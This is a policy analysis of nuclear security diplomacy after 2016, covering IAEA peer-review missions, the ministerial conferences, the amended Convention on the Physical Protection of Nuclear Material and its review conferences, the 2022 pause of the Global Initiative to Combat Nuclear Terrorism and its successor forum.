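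By the end of 2024 the agency had conducted 108 missions in 63 countries since the service began. At least 27 took place after 2016, leaving at most 81 in the previous 21 years, or just under four a year. Outside the pandemic, the later rate has been five or six a year. That is above the earlier average, but a 21-year average hides any rise during the summits, when, as Holgate recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), more and more countries asked for reviews. Roth and Bunn compared the periods more closely and found that about as many countries were receiving missions after 2016 as before. Demand did not collapse when the summits ended, but the programme did not grow as the action plan's supporters had hoped.

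The IAEA recommends a follow-up mission three to four years after the first, but Turkey had its first mission in 2003 and its second in 2021. If just the 63 countries that had already hosted a mission hosted one every four years, the agency would need to organise about 16 a year, nearly three times its recent rate. It would need more experts and money, as well as requests from the governments.

Governments have published few of the results. Roth and Bunn name Canada, Germany, Australia and Sweden as countries that released some of their findings, and Hiroshima for Global Peace adds the Netherlands and Japan. Japan did so in December 2019, and no other country followed in 2020 or 2021. The agency announces missions in press releases, which contain little about how well the country did. It also keeps a database of more than 500 good practices that review teams have collected, which officials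 can consult through a designated contact in each country. Engineers can use the database to learn how other countries solved a problem, but neighbouring governments cannot use it to check whether a particular site has adequate protection.

Some of this secrecy is justified because a full report would describe a site's weaknesses. Participants in the Nuclear Security Summit therefore promised to share findings only where they could do so without exposing sensitive information. The countries that published extracts have shown that this is possible. The promise to communicate results "more generously" has had no visible effect on most of the others.

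### The ministerial conferences

The IAEA's second ministerial conference on nuclear security met in Vienna on 5–9 December 2016, eight months after the last summit. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Hosts Nuclear Security Meeting* (2017) reports that 139 states sent representatives, compared with 125 at the first conference in 2013. Several participants thought the meeting had made some progress but was less successful than the summits.

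Roth and Bunn were more critical. At the conference, ministers gave five-minute statements with no real discussion. No country made a major new commitment, and very few announced meaningful progress. The joint declaration was even weaker than the one from 2013. The experts' sessions went better, and Roth and Bunn concluded that the agency was good at bringing specialists together but had more difficulty getting politicians to make decisions.

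A pledging session like the one Findlay had proposed would have let ministers announce pledges, but someone would still have had to gather them beforehand, as officials did for the summits. Holgate writes in The Foreign Service Journal that attempts to bring the summits' "culture of deliverables" to the ministerial conferences have failed.

More ministers attended the third conference, in 2020, according to Neakrase, and governments again agreed on a declaration. Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that the agency took the text into account when preparing its nuclear security plan for 2022–2025. A declaration without pledges can therefore still be useful, because the staff can treat its wording as agreed policy. This also gives governments a reason to dispute the wording. In March 2026 the G77 insisted that the agency's annual review of nuclear security keep to terms members had accepted in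 earlier declarations and resolutions.

The fourth conference took place on 20–24 May 2024. Fewer ministers came than in 2020, and for the first time the governments failed to agree on a declaration. The conference's two presidents instead issued a statement, which did not need everyone's consent. On 23 July the officials who had led the negotiations sent it to the IAEA, which circulated it to all members as INFCIRC/1233. More than 70 countries supported the statement, more than had attended any summit but fewer than half of the agency's members.

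The published accounts explain the failure only in general terms. Holgate points to a renewed divide between richer and poorer countries over how serious the threat of nuclear terrorism is. Neakrase emphasises that the war in Ukraine had deepened divisions within the IAEA and made negotiations at its annual General Conference harder. Neither names the government or the sentence that prevented agreement. Because a declaration required consensus, a single state could have blocked it, so the failure does not show how many governments objected.

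Later statements show which subjects divided the members, though they are only indirect evidence about the May 2024 conference. European governments wanted criticism of Russia's conduct in Ukraine. Developing countries wanted limits on the agency's role and assurances that security rules would not obstruct civil nuclear power. In September 2026 Iran demanded that the board condemn attacks on its nuclear facilities, but the American strikes took place in June 2025, so they cannot explain the failure at the conference.

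The members could still agree on less prominent texts. Four months after the ministerial conference, the General Conference adopted the resolution *Nuclear Security* (IAEA, 2024). It passed another in September 2025, which reaffirmed the agency's central role, according to the IAEA's statement to a United Nations meeting (IAEA, 2025). To make use of the ministerial conference's expert discussions, the staff surveyed participants in November 2024, consulted the chairs of the technical sessions in February 2025 and announced a series of webinars that May. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

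### The objections of members outside the summits

Some IAEA members resented the action plan because the states behind it had not invited them to the summits. They believed that a selected group should not set the programme of an organisation to which they all belonged. Roth and Bunn found that this resentment made it difficult for the agency to pursue ideas from the summits. The agency's staff responded cautiously and seldom mentioned the meetings. By 2020 the main exceptions were 11 information circulars issued on behalf of participating states and a brief reference in the annual resolutions.

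The G77 has set out the wider case against an ambitious international agenda. Its statement on the draft plan for 2026–2029 starts from the principle that each state is entirely responsible for nuclear security on its own territory. The group says the agency should help when a government asks, including with training and equipment, and that all members should decide the agency's priorities through the General Conference. It also says security measures should not hinder trade in nuclear material and technology for peaceful purposes, or take priority away from technical assistance.

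These demands reflect practical concerns. More than thirty IAEA members, many of them in the G77, are at some stage of starting a nuclear power programme. A government planning its first reactor has reason to worry that suppliers will turn voluntary security guidance into a condition of sale, or that new requirements will raise the price. The G77 is particularly concerned about small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to sell to countries without large electricity grids. It insists that security considerations must not become preconditions for acquiring them.

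The G77 objects to a "holistic or integrated approach" to safety, security and safeguards in reactor design. Engineers have good reasons to consider the three together, since a door that slows down a thief can also slow down an evacuation. But safeguards inspections are compulsory for most countries, while the IAEA's security guidance is voluntary, and governments that want to keep it voluntary have an interest in keeping the subjects separate. They have had some success. According to the G77, IAEA staff have told members that the phrase no longer appears in the agency's safety and security reports. The summit states had wanted the agency to use "synergies" between its safety and security programmes.

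Iran (2026), which took no part in the summits, supported the G77's position at the board meeting in September 2026. It also argued that discussions of nuclear security lacked credibility while the board refused to condemn the attacks on Iranian facilities, and alleged that leaks of confidential information had helped saboteurs. Iran has an obvious interest in presenting the agency as unreliable, and its statement gives no evidence of leaks that helped saboteurs. Still, a government that believes the allegation will be reluctant to let foreign experts inspect its defences.

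Exclusion from the summits explains only part of this resistance. India and China both attended, yet both support the G77's statements. India's ambassador delivered a G77 statement on nuclear safety at the March 2026 board meeting. Inviting more countries to Washington might have reduced the resentment, but it would not have settled the disagreements about money and sovereignty.

Holgate writes that nuclear security will remain "stuck in bloc politics" as long as nonaligned states regard it as a favour to the West, or believe that nuclear disarmament would remove the terrorist threat. Neakrase, who also worked for years to promote the summits' agenda, puts more of the responsibility on the agenda's supporters. In her view, they presented nuclear security mainly as a matter of counterterrorism and paid too little attention to countries that care more about energy and development. Her explanation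 fits the developing countries' behaviour better. They recognise the agency's central role and ask for more of its assistance, and 163 countries nominated people for its training courses in 2024. But they resist an agenda that others have written, especially one that might restrict their access to technology.

The argument over priorities continued as the agency prepared its next four-year plan. The IAEA had intended to submit the plan for 2026–2029 to its board in September 2025. In March 2026 the G77 still called it "upcoming" and noted that the agency would continue to implement the plan for 2022–2025. The group did not explain the delay.

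### Gift baskets as information circulars

The summits' work could also continue without consensus among all the members. Several gift baskets became information circulars, which any country could join.

Neakrase finds that most of the original circulars have stagnated, that only three still produce much activity, and that only a handful of countries have joined any of them since 2016.

| Circular | Subject | Leading countries | Activity |
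|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/908 | Threats from insiders | Belgium and the United States | Second international symposium in March 2024 |
| INFCIRC/909 | Transport security | United Kingdom | Continuing cooperation among participants |
| INFCIRC/912 | Reducing civilian use of HEU | Norway | Several symposia, with a fourth planned for March 2026 |

The insider circular deals with employees who might steal material or help others steal it. Its 2024 symposium drew participants from more than 50 countries, about as many as a summit, though they were specialists rather than heads of government. INFCIRC/869, the 2014 promise to write the intent of the IAEA's guidance into national rules, is not among Neakrase's three active circulars. It was the most demanding of the gift baskets and would probably have strengthened security the most if governments had carried it out.

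All three active circulars have at least one government that organises the work, and they cover practical subjects on which officials can share experience without revealing much about their own weaknesses. This may explain why the circulars have lasted, but it also makes a well-attended symposium weak evidence that countries are keeping their pledges.

Twenty-one countries had joined INFCIRC/912 by 2021, among them Nigeria, Chile and the Philippines. The circular includes a standard form for governments to report their civilian holdings of highly enriched uranium and their efforts to reduce them. If countries completed it regularly, others could follow their progress. Norway filed a report in August 2019 and Australia in January 2020. Hiroshima for Global Peace found no further submissions in 2021 from the countries it surveys. The Netherlands, Norway and South Korea promoted the form in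 a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but wrote only that states "may consider" using it.

Some participants did reduce their stocks. The IAEA helped remove HEU from Nigeria after 2016, and in September 2021 Norway agreed to work with the United States to eliminate all of Norway's HEU. These projects also depended on American help and arrangements outside the circular, so it is hard to tell how much the joint pledge contributed.

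Governments used the method again in 2024, when the ministerial conference failed to agree on a declaration. Two groups issued joint statements, which the agency circulated that June as INFCIRC/1216 and INFCIRC/1217. One is on advanced nuclear energy technologies and the other is on the role of security in expanding nuclear power. At least 25 countries endorsed each statement. Both connect security with energy, the subject that matters most to many developing countries. Neakrase thinks governments have used such statements too little since the summits, and recommends them if the 2028 conference also ends without consensus.

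## The amended Convention on physical protection and its review conferences

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2005, is legally binding, unlike the commitments governments make through information circulars. It is the only treaty that requires countries to protect their civilian nuclear material and facilities. It also gave the summits' supporters one future meeting that did not depend on continued political interest, because the IAEA had to convene the parties five years after the amendment took effect.

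### What the amendment requires

The amendment added much to the Convention's old rules on international transport, as the consolidated text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019) shows. The new Article 2A requires each party to maintain a physical protection system for all its civilian nuclear material and facilities. It must guard against theft, locate and recover missing material, prevent sabotage, and limit the harm from radiation if sabotage succeeds. Each party must also pass the necessary laws and appoint an authority to carry them out.

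Many countries with nuclear power plants have no HEU or separated plutonium to steal, but sabotage still matters there because an attacker could release radiation by damaging a reactor or its cooling system.

The amendment lists twelve principles for a national system. The regulator should be independent of any agency that promotes nuclear energy, for example, and operators should have the main responsibility for protecting their sites. Defences should have several layers, and the most attractive material should have the strongest protection.

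Some duties also matter to countries with no nuclear industry. Parties must criminalize nuclear smuggling and sabotage under their own law. They must either extradite any suspect found on their territory or pass the case to their prosecutors, and they cannot refuse extradition solely because the motive was political. They must also decide how to warn another country if they learn of a credible threat to sabotage one of its plants.

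The treaty's wording leaves governments considerable freedom. The protection system must be "appropriate", and the twelve principles apply only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The treaty is much more specific about transport. When at least 2 kilograms of plutonium crosses a border, escorts must watch it constantly and stay in close contact with a response force. The treaty sets no comparable minimum for the same plutonium in domestic storage.

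The treaty excludes military material altogether. It also does not govern what armed forces do during a war, which international humanitarian law covers instead.

### The last push for ratification

The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties to the original convention, so the number required rose by two for every three countries that joined it. The United States had been urging others to ratify since 2009 but did not complete its own ratification until 31 July 2015.

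On 22 February 2016 the amendment needed ratification by 11 more countries to enter into force, as Schneidmiller (2016) reported in *IAEA Chief Presses for CPPNM Amendment Entry Into Force*. By 1 April, the last day of the Washington summit, it needed two, according to the White House's *Status of the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* (2016). Azerbaijan, a summit participant, had deposited its ratification the day before. Nicaragua, which had never attended a summit, deposited the last one needed on 8 April. That brought the total to 102 of the convention's 152 parties, and the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May* announced the news the same day.

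Nine countries had completed the process in less than six weeks, compared with an average of less than one a month over the preceding ten and a half years. This is some of the best evidence that a summit deadline made governments act, but the deadline probably made them act sooner more than it changed their minds. Some had already approved the amendment at home and only had to deliver the document to Vienna.

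### How Article 16 works

The rules for reviewing the treaty are in Article 16, and they treat the first conference differently from all later ones:

1. Five years after the amendment takes effect, the IAEA's director general, who acts as the treaty's official custodian, must convene a conference. No country has to ask for it.
2. The parties review how they are carrying out the treaty and whether its text is still adequate "in the light of the then prevailing situation".
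3. At least five years must then pass before another conference.
4. Another conference takes place only if a majority of the parties submit a proposal for one to the IAEA.

The review conferences will stop if the parties do nothing. Holding one requires someone to gather support from dozens of governments, whereas a summit needed only one willing host.

The original convention's provision for review conferences produced little. NTI describes a single conference, held over three days in the autumn of 1992, at which 35 parties unanimously expressed their full support for the treaty. Neakrase (2025), in *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*, dates the meeting to 1997 and says it produced only a short document, an outcome that negotiators in 2022 were anxious not to repeat.

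The summit states had wanted more than one conference. In their action plan for the IAEA, those that belonged to the convention promised to advocate "regular review conferences". Amano, the head of the agency, also announced plans for periodic reviews and annual meetings of national contact officials. Yet by early 2020, Roth and Bunn found that many of the states behind the action plan, including the United States, were reluctant to support any conference after the one due in 2021, though they do not explain why. The reluctance is revealing because supporting another conference would have required very little of these governments, and they had promised to do it less than four years earlier.

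### The 2022 conference

The pandemic delayed the first conference by about a year. It opened in Vienna on 28 March 2022, a little over a month after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA's *Conference of the Parties to the Amendment to the Convention* records that 106 parties took part, about twice as many countries as attended any summit. Another 24 states came as observers, including 17 that belonged to the original convention but had not accepted the amendment. Ambassadors from Switzerland and Nigeria presided jointly.

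The parties agreed by consensus on a substantial outcome document. This was not inevitable, since the IAEA's ministerial conference failed to do the same two years later. Long preparation probably helped. National contacts had called for a planning meeting as early as November 2017, and the parties later held two rounds of expert talks and two preparatory committee meetings. They spent much of that time on procedure, including whether to admit non-governmental organisations.

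The treaty's limits may also have helped. Russian troops had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in early March. Because the convention does not govern the conduct of armed forces in war, delegates could condemn the seizure without having to decide whether Russia had violated the treaty.

Neakrase credits the conference's success partly to its programme, which covered broad themes instead of going through the treaty article by article. Countries presented their own experience, although few of the speakers came from Africa or Latin America. The parties disagreed about scope, and some wanted to limit the discussion to a narrow idea of physical protection that excluded subjects such as cyber attacks. Neakrase argues that the treaty's principles on security culture and emergency planning already go beyond fences and guards.

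### The request for another conference

The parties also had to decide whether to hold a second conference. On 24 March 2022, four days before the meeting opened, the American mission in Vienna sent the IAEA a joint proposal for further reviews. The IAEA's *Communication dated 24 March 2022 received from the Permanent Mission* (2022) lists 49 countries supporting the proposal, including the United States, along with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy body.

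The amendment had 123 parties in early 2020, so a majority meant at least 62, more than the states named. Neakrase reports that a majority did make the request, so others must have added their support. The majority asked the IAEA to hold the next conference no later than six years after the first, and the outcome document recorded the request.

The United States had gone from resisting further conferences to organising the request for one. The change of administration in January 2021 is the most likely reason, though neither Roth and Bunn nor Neakrase discusses it. Most of the 49 countries on the list were European. Nigeria and Ghana were the only African countries, and none were from Latin America. The proposal needed a majority, but it began with much the same governments that had led the summits, even though the treaty's membership was far wider.

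### What the treaty adds to the action plans, and what it lacks

A treaty obligation survives a change of government. A new president can ignore an action plan that a predecessor endorsed, but must give 180 days' written notice to leave the convention. Any country can join, whereas the summits were criticized for inviting only some. Countries that join must pass laws and give a regulator enough authority and money to do its work, and the IAEA helps them draft the legislation. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, either can ultimately take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of that procedure.

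The treaty does much less to establish whether governments keep their promises. It provides for no inspectors. Under Article 14, each party must inform the IAEA of its laws and regulations implementing the treaty, and the agency passes this information to the other parties. The treaty doesn't require a government to publish the information or describe how well its system works. A country could adopt an excellent law and report it to the IAEA while leaving a reactor site with too few guards, and no other party would have the right to check. Even the duty to report laws needs reinforcement, since Neakrase urges parties to use the 2027 conference to submit this information or update earlier submissions.

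The review conference does not fill this gap. Neakrase, one of its strongest supporters, believes it should not become a formal reporting or assessment exercise. She would prefer governments to discuss their difficulties openly and announce improvements, as leaders did at the summits. They could also ask for help, report lessons from security incidents or issue joint statements with like-minded countries. Before the 2022 conference, the United States offered a template for national statements that covered recent progress and how a country had adapted its laws to new threats. If governments used such a template regularly, others could compare one statement with the next, which the action plans never made possible. The comparisons would still depend on what governments chose to disclose.

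Neakrase also proposes that the parties treat the text as "evergreen", meaning that it can cover new dangers without amendment. The treaty requires protection against theft and sabotage but does not specify the method of attack, so the same duty applies whether the attacker uses a bomb, a drone or a computer. This is a sensible reading, especially since the last amendment took almost 11 years to come into force. But such general wording also makes it difficult to show that a government has not met its obligations.

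### Membership and preparations for 2027

More countries have continued to join, but at a slower pace.

| Period | Parties to the amendment | Average number joining each year |
|---|---:|---:|
| April 2010–April 2016 | 35 to 102 | 11 |
| April 2016–February 2020 | 102 to 123 | 5 to 6 |
| February 2020–April 2025 | 123 to 138 | 3 |

The end of the summits is only one possible reason. The countries most interested in the treaty had already joined, and many of the rest had no nuclear material and few officials to work on the treaty. The pandemic also disrupted parliaments and diplomacy. Mongolia became the 138th party on 25 April 2025, and its officials credited the IAEA's legal and technical help, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025). The agency held three regional workshops in 2024 to encourage other countries to join, including one for island states in the Indian Ocean and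 the Pacific.

At that point 27 countries belonged to the original convention but not to the amendment. NTI (2026), in the latest edition of its index of countries' nuclear security, counts 47 that have not ratified the amendment. The larger number must include countries that never joined the original convention. Sarah Case-Lackner of the VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament and non-proliferation, points out that some of the countries outside the amendment have no reactors but are places where shipowners register their vessels. Their absence makes it harder to prosecute crimes involving nuclear cargo at sea.

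The IAEA plans to hold the second review conference on 5–9 April 2027, almost as early as the five-year minimum allows. In mid-2025 Neakrase warned that the agency could not start detailed preparations until the parties told it what they wanted. If they gave no instructions that September, she expected it to hold just one preparatory meeting in 2026, mainly on procedure. She recommended reusing the 2022 rules so that diplomats could spend their time on substance, and planning what to do if they failed to reach consensus. On 23 and 24 November 2026 the VCDNP brought diplomats from the parties together to help them prepare.

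The parties will again have to decide whether to hold another review conference, because their last request covered only the one in 2027. A third conference would need a new request from a majority of the parties, which means at least 70 countries if membership is still 138. NTI reports that the United States has suspended international cooperation on nuclear security, so it may not collect the names of supporting countries this time.

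In Neakrase's view, the most ambitious solution would be to make the conferences permanent, with each one setting the date of the next. She takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members agreed in 1995 to hold regular reviews. The parties could then stop gathering signatures every five years, and national officials would know when they next had to report progress. The parties could adopt this arrangement by agreement at the 2027 conference, but writing it into Article 16 would take another amendment, which two-thirds of them would have to ratify.

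## The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and its suspension in 2022

The meetings of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism were not based on a treaty, unlike the amended Convention's review conferences. They relied on the initiative's two chairs, the United States and Russia, and stopped in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### How the initiative worked

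Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced the initiative in St Petersburg on 15 July 2006. Thirteen countries, including China, met in Rabat that October and endorsed eight principles. Two concern protecting nuclear and radioactive material and securing civilian nuclear facilities. The others cover detecting and recovering stolen material, denying terrorists money and refuge, prosecuting them, responding to attacks and sharing information.

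A government joined the initiative by endorsing its principles in a letter, provided both chairs agreed. Membership reached 82 in less than four years and then almost stopped growing. *Ten Years of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* (Erästö and Herbach, 2016) is the most detailed public account of the initiative. The Dutch and Finnish foreign ministries commissioned it while both countries held posts in the initiative.

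The initiative appealed to countries because they could train their officials at little cost and without admitting serious weaknesses. Members included Israel and 29 countries from the Non-Aligned Movement, among them India and Pakistan, but Iran and South Africa did not join. Unlike the summits, the initiative was open to any state willing to accept its principles. Matthew Bunn told Erästö and Herbach that this was why few people questioned its legitimacy.

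Members elected the chairs by majority vote for four-year terms and kept the United States and Russia in 2010 and 2015. A plenary of all members met about every two years and normally decided by consensus, though it could vote if consensus failed. Between plenaries, one country coordinated an Implementation and Assessment Group, which planned activities and supervised three working groups:

- The detection group helped countries find smuggled material, at first at borders and later inland. The Netherlands led it, then Finland.
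- The forensics group, under Australia, dealt with analysing seized material to find out where it came from and to support a prosecution.
- The response and mitigation group, under Morocco, prepared countries for the emergency after an attack.

Members chose these subjects in 2010 and 2011 largely to fill gaps. The IAEA was not yet doing much on detection or forensics. Spain, the first coordinator, proposed adding emergency response because nobody had made a sustained international effort to prepare for nuclear terrorism.

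By April 2016 members had held 85 events in 30 countries, including 39 seminars and workshops and 22 exercises. Some exercises were tabletop discussions of an invented incident, and others took place in the field. In March 2015, for instance, the Netherlands staged a mock trial in The Hague to examine whether a court would accept evidence from nuclear forensics experts. The working groups also wrote eight guides. As the IAEA published more guidance, its officials worried that two sets of guidance might confuse governments, and the initiative shifted further towards exercises.

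The initiative's effect on members' capabilities is hard to judge because no one measured them, and attendance figures exist for only half of the workshops and exercises. Those events drew an average of 19 countries, out of more than 80 members. Erästö and Herbach also found that all but five of the 30 host countries had attended the 2010 summit, so governments that were already interested in nuclear security did much of the work.

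The specialists interviewed were mostly positive. Bunn said that exercises had exposed weaknesses in emergency response and helped to fix them. William Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, thought the most important result might be the everyday contacts, hardly visible to outsiders, between officials who would need one another's help in a real incident. A Finnish member of the detection group was less satisfied. He said governments insisted on keeping their own incompatible databases, even though they could have shared a system without sharing secret data.

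### What the 2016 plan asked for and left out

The summit's action plan mostly endorsed this programme. In it, the participating states promised to host exercises, make them harder over time and apply the lessons of each event to the next. They also promised to invite other members to observe their national exercises and to involve industry and the medical community. One item concerned how governments would deal with each other during a nuclear security crisis.

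Roth and Bunn point out that the plan did not focus on guarding or accounting for nuclear weapons, weapons-usable nuclear material or the most dangerous facilities, although two of the initiative's eight principles cover such security. The plan only suggested expert meetings on other subjects that the principles allowed.

In the initiative's first ten years, only one event dealt specifically with facility security. NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, a chronology of the initiative, describes how Kazakhstan and eight other countries simulated a terrorist seizure of a nuclear facility outside Almaty in June 2008.

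Officials who worked in the initiative defended its division of labour with the IAEA. Three told Erästö and Herbach that facilities were the IAEA's responsibility, and another said nuclear facilities were already better guarded than anything else. A member of the detection group called detection "a kind of plan B" for when security at a site had failed. Tobey replied that the IAEA had no jurisdiction over some facilities, and asked why the two bodies could not work on the problem together.

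Tobey's point about jurisdiction was fairly weak, because the initiative also excluded the military material of countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His question about cooperation was harder to answer. The IAEA could advise on civilian sites only when a government asked, and an exercise among countries that already trained together might have prompted some to ask. Detection is also a poor substitute for guarding the material, because stolen HEU is small in quantity, gives off little radiation and may never pass a detector.

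### Russia's double position in 2016

Russia boycotted the Washington summit but still addressed the leaders attending it. Nine governments, led by Russia and the United States as co-chairs, released the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on the Contributions of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear* (2016) on 24 March, a week before the summit opened. They reported on two years of workshops and guides and promised more, but did not mention the action plan the summit was about to adopt.

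Putin said he stayed away from the summit because Russia could not accept documents it had too little part in writing. In the Global Initiative, Russia had the influence he wanted. Its diplomats ran the plenaries jointly with the Americans, oversaw the programme and had a say over every new member. Russia was willing to work on nuclear terrorism as an equal partner, but objected to a US-led group setting the agenda for bodies to which it also belonged. Its dispute with the West over Ukraine had not yet affected the initiative.

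One of the initiative's two chairs had therefore never endorsed the summits' plan for it. This probably did little practical damage, because the plan added little to what the initiative was already doing. It would have mattered more if the summit states had tried to use the plan to expand the initiative into new subjects.

### From Tokyo to Buenos Aires

The initiative's work continued for at least three years after the summits. NTI's chronology, which omits some events, lists 11 workshops and exercises between May 2016 and June 2019. In October 2016, Romania and INTERPOL held a regional exercise on cooperation between agencies. Hungary hosted a workshop in April 2018 on responding to the theft of radiological material, and Mexico held a field exercise the following month. Nigeria joined in 2017 and hosted a workshop with the UN's counter-terrorism office in 2019.

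The plenary in Tokyo on 1–2 June 2017 kept the three working groups' subjects as priorities. Its methods were closer to those of the summits than earlier meetings' had been. Roth and Bunn note that some delegations reported publicly on their progress, as Pakistan did on its nuclear security training centre. Members received a briefing on threats. Argentina asked for more work on the security of radioactive sources, and the country coordinating the programme supported the request.

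Argentina hosted the next plenary in Buenos Aires on 5–7 June 2019, along with a demonstration of how police should respond to a radiological attack. Members chose Morocco as coordinator until 2021. The initiative had 89 members by the end of 2019, three more than in 2016. NTI's chronology gives 90, so another country may have joined later.

Roth and Bunn, relying partly on an American official, concluded that members had kept supporting the initiative since the summits and had become better at coordinating in the three working groups' fields. They found no public evidence that the initiative had contributed significantly to security at nuclear sites or during transport.

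In the same paper, presented in early 2020, they proposed a fourth working group to deal with that. The group would organise activities, write documents and suggest what governments should do next. The initiative suited the task because nearly all countries with weapons-usable nuclear material or nuclear power plants belonged to it, and others could join. It was also "practically the only related area" in which the United States and Russia still cooperated.

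The proposal was sensible, but it needed Russian support because creating a working group required a decision by the plenary, which Russia co-chaired. Moscow might have found a discussion among dozens of countries easier to accept than direct cooperation with the Americans, which it had mostly ended in 2014. NTI's chronology records the plan for Hungary to host the next plenary in 2021, but it doesn't list the meeting itself or any exercises after June 2019. The initiative may therefore have been much less active even before the war, probably mainly because of the pandemic.

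### The pause

NTI records that in 2022 a notice on the initiative's website announced that it was "pausing all official meetings of the GICNT and its working groups until further notice". The quoted text doesn't include a reason, but a US State Department announcement, reproduced in ACTMedia's *Under Secretary Jenkins Travels to Romania* (2024), attributes the pause of all official activities to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

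It is less clear who made the decision. Al Jubair (2024), a journalist writing about the initiative's successor, reports that the two chairs "mutually paused" its activities, which would mean Russia agreed. Neither report quotes a Russian official. Russia may have proposed the pause, accepted it or not resisted it.

Many people had expected the initiative to last. In 2016 the White House called it a "durable international institution", and hardly anyone whom Erästö and Herbach interviewed worried that its members might lose the will to continue. As late as November 2019, NTI's fact sheet *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* (2019) described it as a rare success of American and Russian collaboration in this century. This optimism had some basis, because the initiative's programme had survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 intact. But surviving one crisis was limited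 evidence that it could withstand the much harder test of a full-scale war.

Joint leadership by two rival powers, the United States and Russia, had been a major political asset for the initiative because it brought in countries that would have avoided a purely American project. It also meant that a break between the two chairs stopped work for everyone else. The Global Partnership could continue after the G8 expelled Russia in 2014 because Russia was only one of several members, whereas in the Global Initiative it was one of two co-chairs.

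Under the rules, a majority of members could have elected new chairs and continued the initiative, but members held these elections at plenaries, which the existing chairs ran. A vote would also have forced China, India and many non-aligned countries to take sides publicly. A pause avoided this and left open the possibility that the two chairs might one day resume the meetings. Nearly 90 governments lost their working groups, although most had no part in the dispute.

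### The Global Forum

More than two years passed before the United States launched a replacement, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. It organised the forum's first meeting with Romania, in Bucharest on 13–15 November 2024. Laili (2025), in *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)*, gives a participant's account. The 15 sessions covered detection, forensics and response, which had been the old working groups' subjects, as well as law, drones, small modular reactors and the recruitment of women and young people. A keynote address dealt with nuclear security during armed conflict, mainly in Ukraine.

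The war dominated the opening speeches. According to Agerpres' *U.S. ambassador*, a news report on the event, Jenkins, by then an under secretary of state, accused Russia of acting recklessly around Ukrainian nuclear sites. She added that Ukraine had reported losing regulatory control of more than 1,500 radioactive sources since the invasion. The reported loss was a strong practical argument for restarting detection work. But the speeches also placed the forum on one side of the conflict from its first morning, whereas the Global Initiative had tried to keep such disputes out.

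Morocco, a founding member of the old initiative, treated the forum as its continuation. In *Participation of Morocco in the high-level meeting to launch the US initiative* (2024), Morocco's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomes the forum and asks it to become operational and provide training that meets the needs of African countries, especially regarding the Sahel.

Morocco and the United States then organised the second plenary, which met in Rabat on 3–5 February 2026. North Africa Post's *Rabat Hosts 2nd Plenary Meeting of Global Forum to Prevent Radiological* lists forensics, national preparedness, decision-making in a crisis and information sharing among the topics. The forum thus survived the change of administration in Washington in January 2025. Unlike the Global Initiative, which needed two governments to keep working together, the forum depends heavily on the United States. Its position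 is still uncertain, given NTI's finding that the United States has suspended international cooperation on nuclear security.

Published figures for the forum's size are easy to confuse, partly because the number 63 appears twice with different meanings.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---:|---|---|
| 63 | Countries represented in Bucharest in November 2024 | Laili |
| 31 | States behind the Bucharest joint statement, including the two hosts | Al Jubair |
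| 63 | Countries in the NTI Index that are members of the forum, as of October 2026 | NTI (2026) |

Morocco's foreign ministry counted more than 70 countries in Bucharest. Laili's figure is more precise, and she lists the six international organisations separately, but neither account includes a full list of participants. The 31 states are those that publicly supported the text the United States and Romania presented, which affirmed the existing treaties and promised support for the IAEA's nuclear security work. Although all participants could endorse it, about half had not done so when Al Jubair reported.

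NTI does not explain what makes a country a member. It may have counted every country that came to Bucharest, which would explain why the numbers match, or 63 countries may have formally joined. Until that is clear, the 31 endorsements are the better measure of political commitment, though 63 better reflects how many governments want to take part.

### Who is missing

Even by the higher count, the forum has far fewer members than the Global Initiative, which had 89. NTI lists Russia, China and India among the non-members, along with other countries that have nuclear facilities. Russia, China and India had all been active in the Global Initiative. China attended the founding meeting, Russia hosted a field exercise in Moscow in 2012, and India hosted a meeting of the planning group in February 2017.

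Their absence matters more once material has gone missing. It does not directly make any storage site easier to rob, because the Global Initiative did little about guarding material. A laboratory can measure the composition of seized plutonium, but to identify where it came from, investigators need records or samples from the countries that might have produced it. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear stockpiles, is one such country. If smugglers take some of Ukraine's lost radioactive sources across the Russian border, police on both sides will need each other's help, and the initiative no longer provides meetings where they might have got to know each other.

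Other channels remain. Russia, China and India all belong to the IAEA and INTERPOL, and governments can still contact each other directly in an emergency, but they no longer get the regular practice in doing so that Tobey considered so valuable. NTI expects the full effect on nuclear security to become clear only with time.

The forum could still take up facility security, which the Global Initiative avoided, since Laili reports that participants in Bucharest discussed it. But Roth and Bunn had wanted a working group on the subject largely because Russia and nearly every other country with dangerous material would have taken part.

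## The United Nations, INTERPOL and the Global Partnership after 2016

The United States and Russia stopped leading the Global Initiative together in 2022, but both still belong to INTERPOL and sit on the UN committee that oversees Resolution 1540. The Global Partnership has worked without Russia since 2014. The UN, INTERPOL and the Global Partnership therefore had very different relations with Russia when the summits handed work to them. They also had very different powers.

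### Resolution 1540 and its missing standard

On paper, Resolution 1540 requires more than any other rule on nuclear security. It obliges every UN member to provide "appropriate effective" security and accounting for all its nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material, including the military material that the amended Convention excludes. But Roth and Bunn point out that no one has defined what measures a country needs to meet that standard. A government that keeps plutonium behind a single fence can report that it complies, and the committee's experts have no agreed test for disputing the claim.

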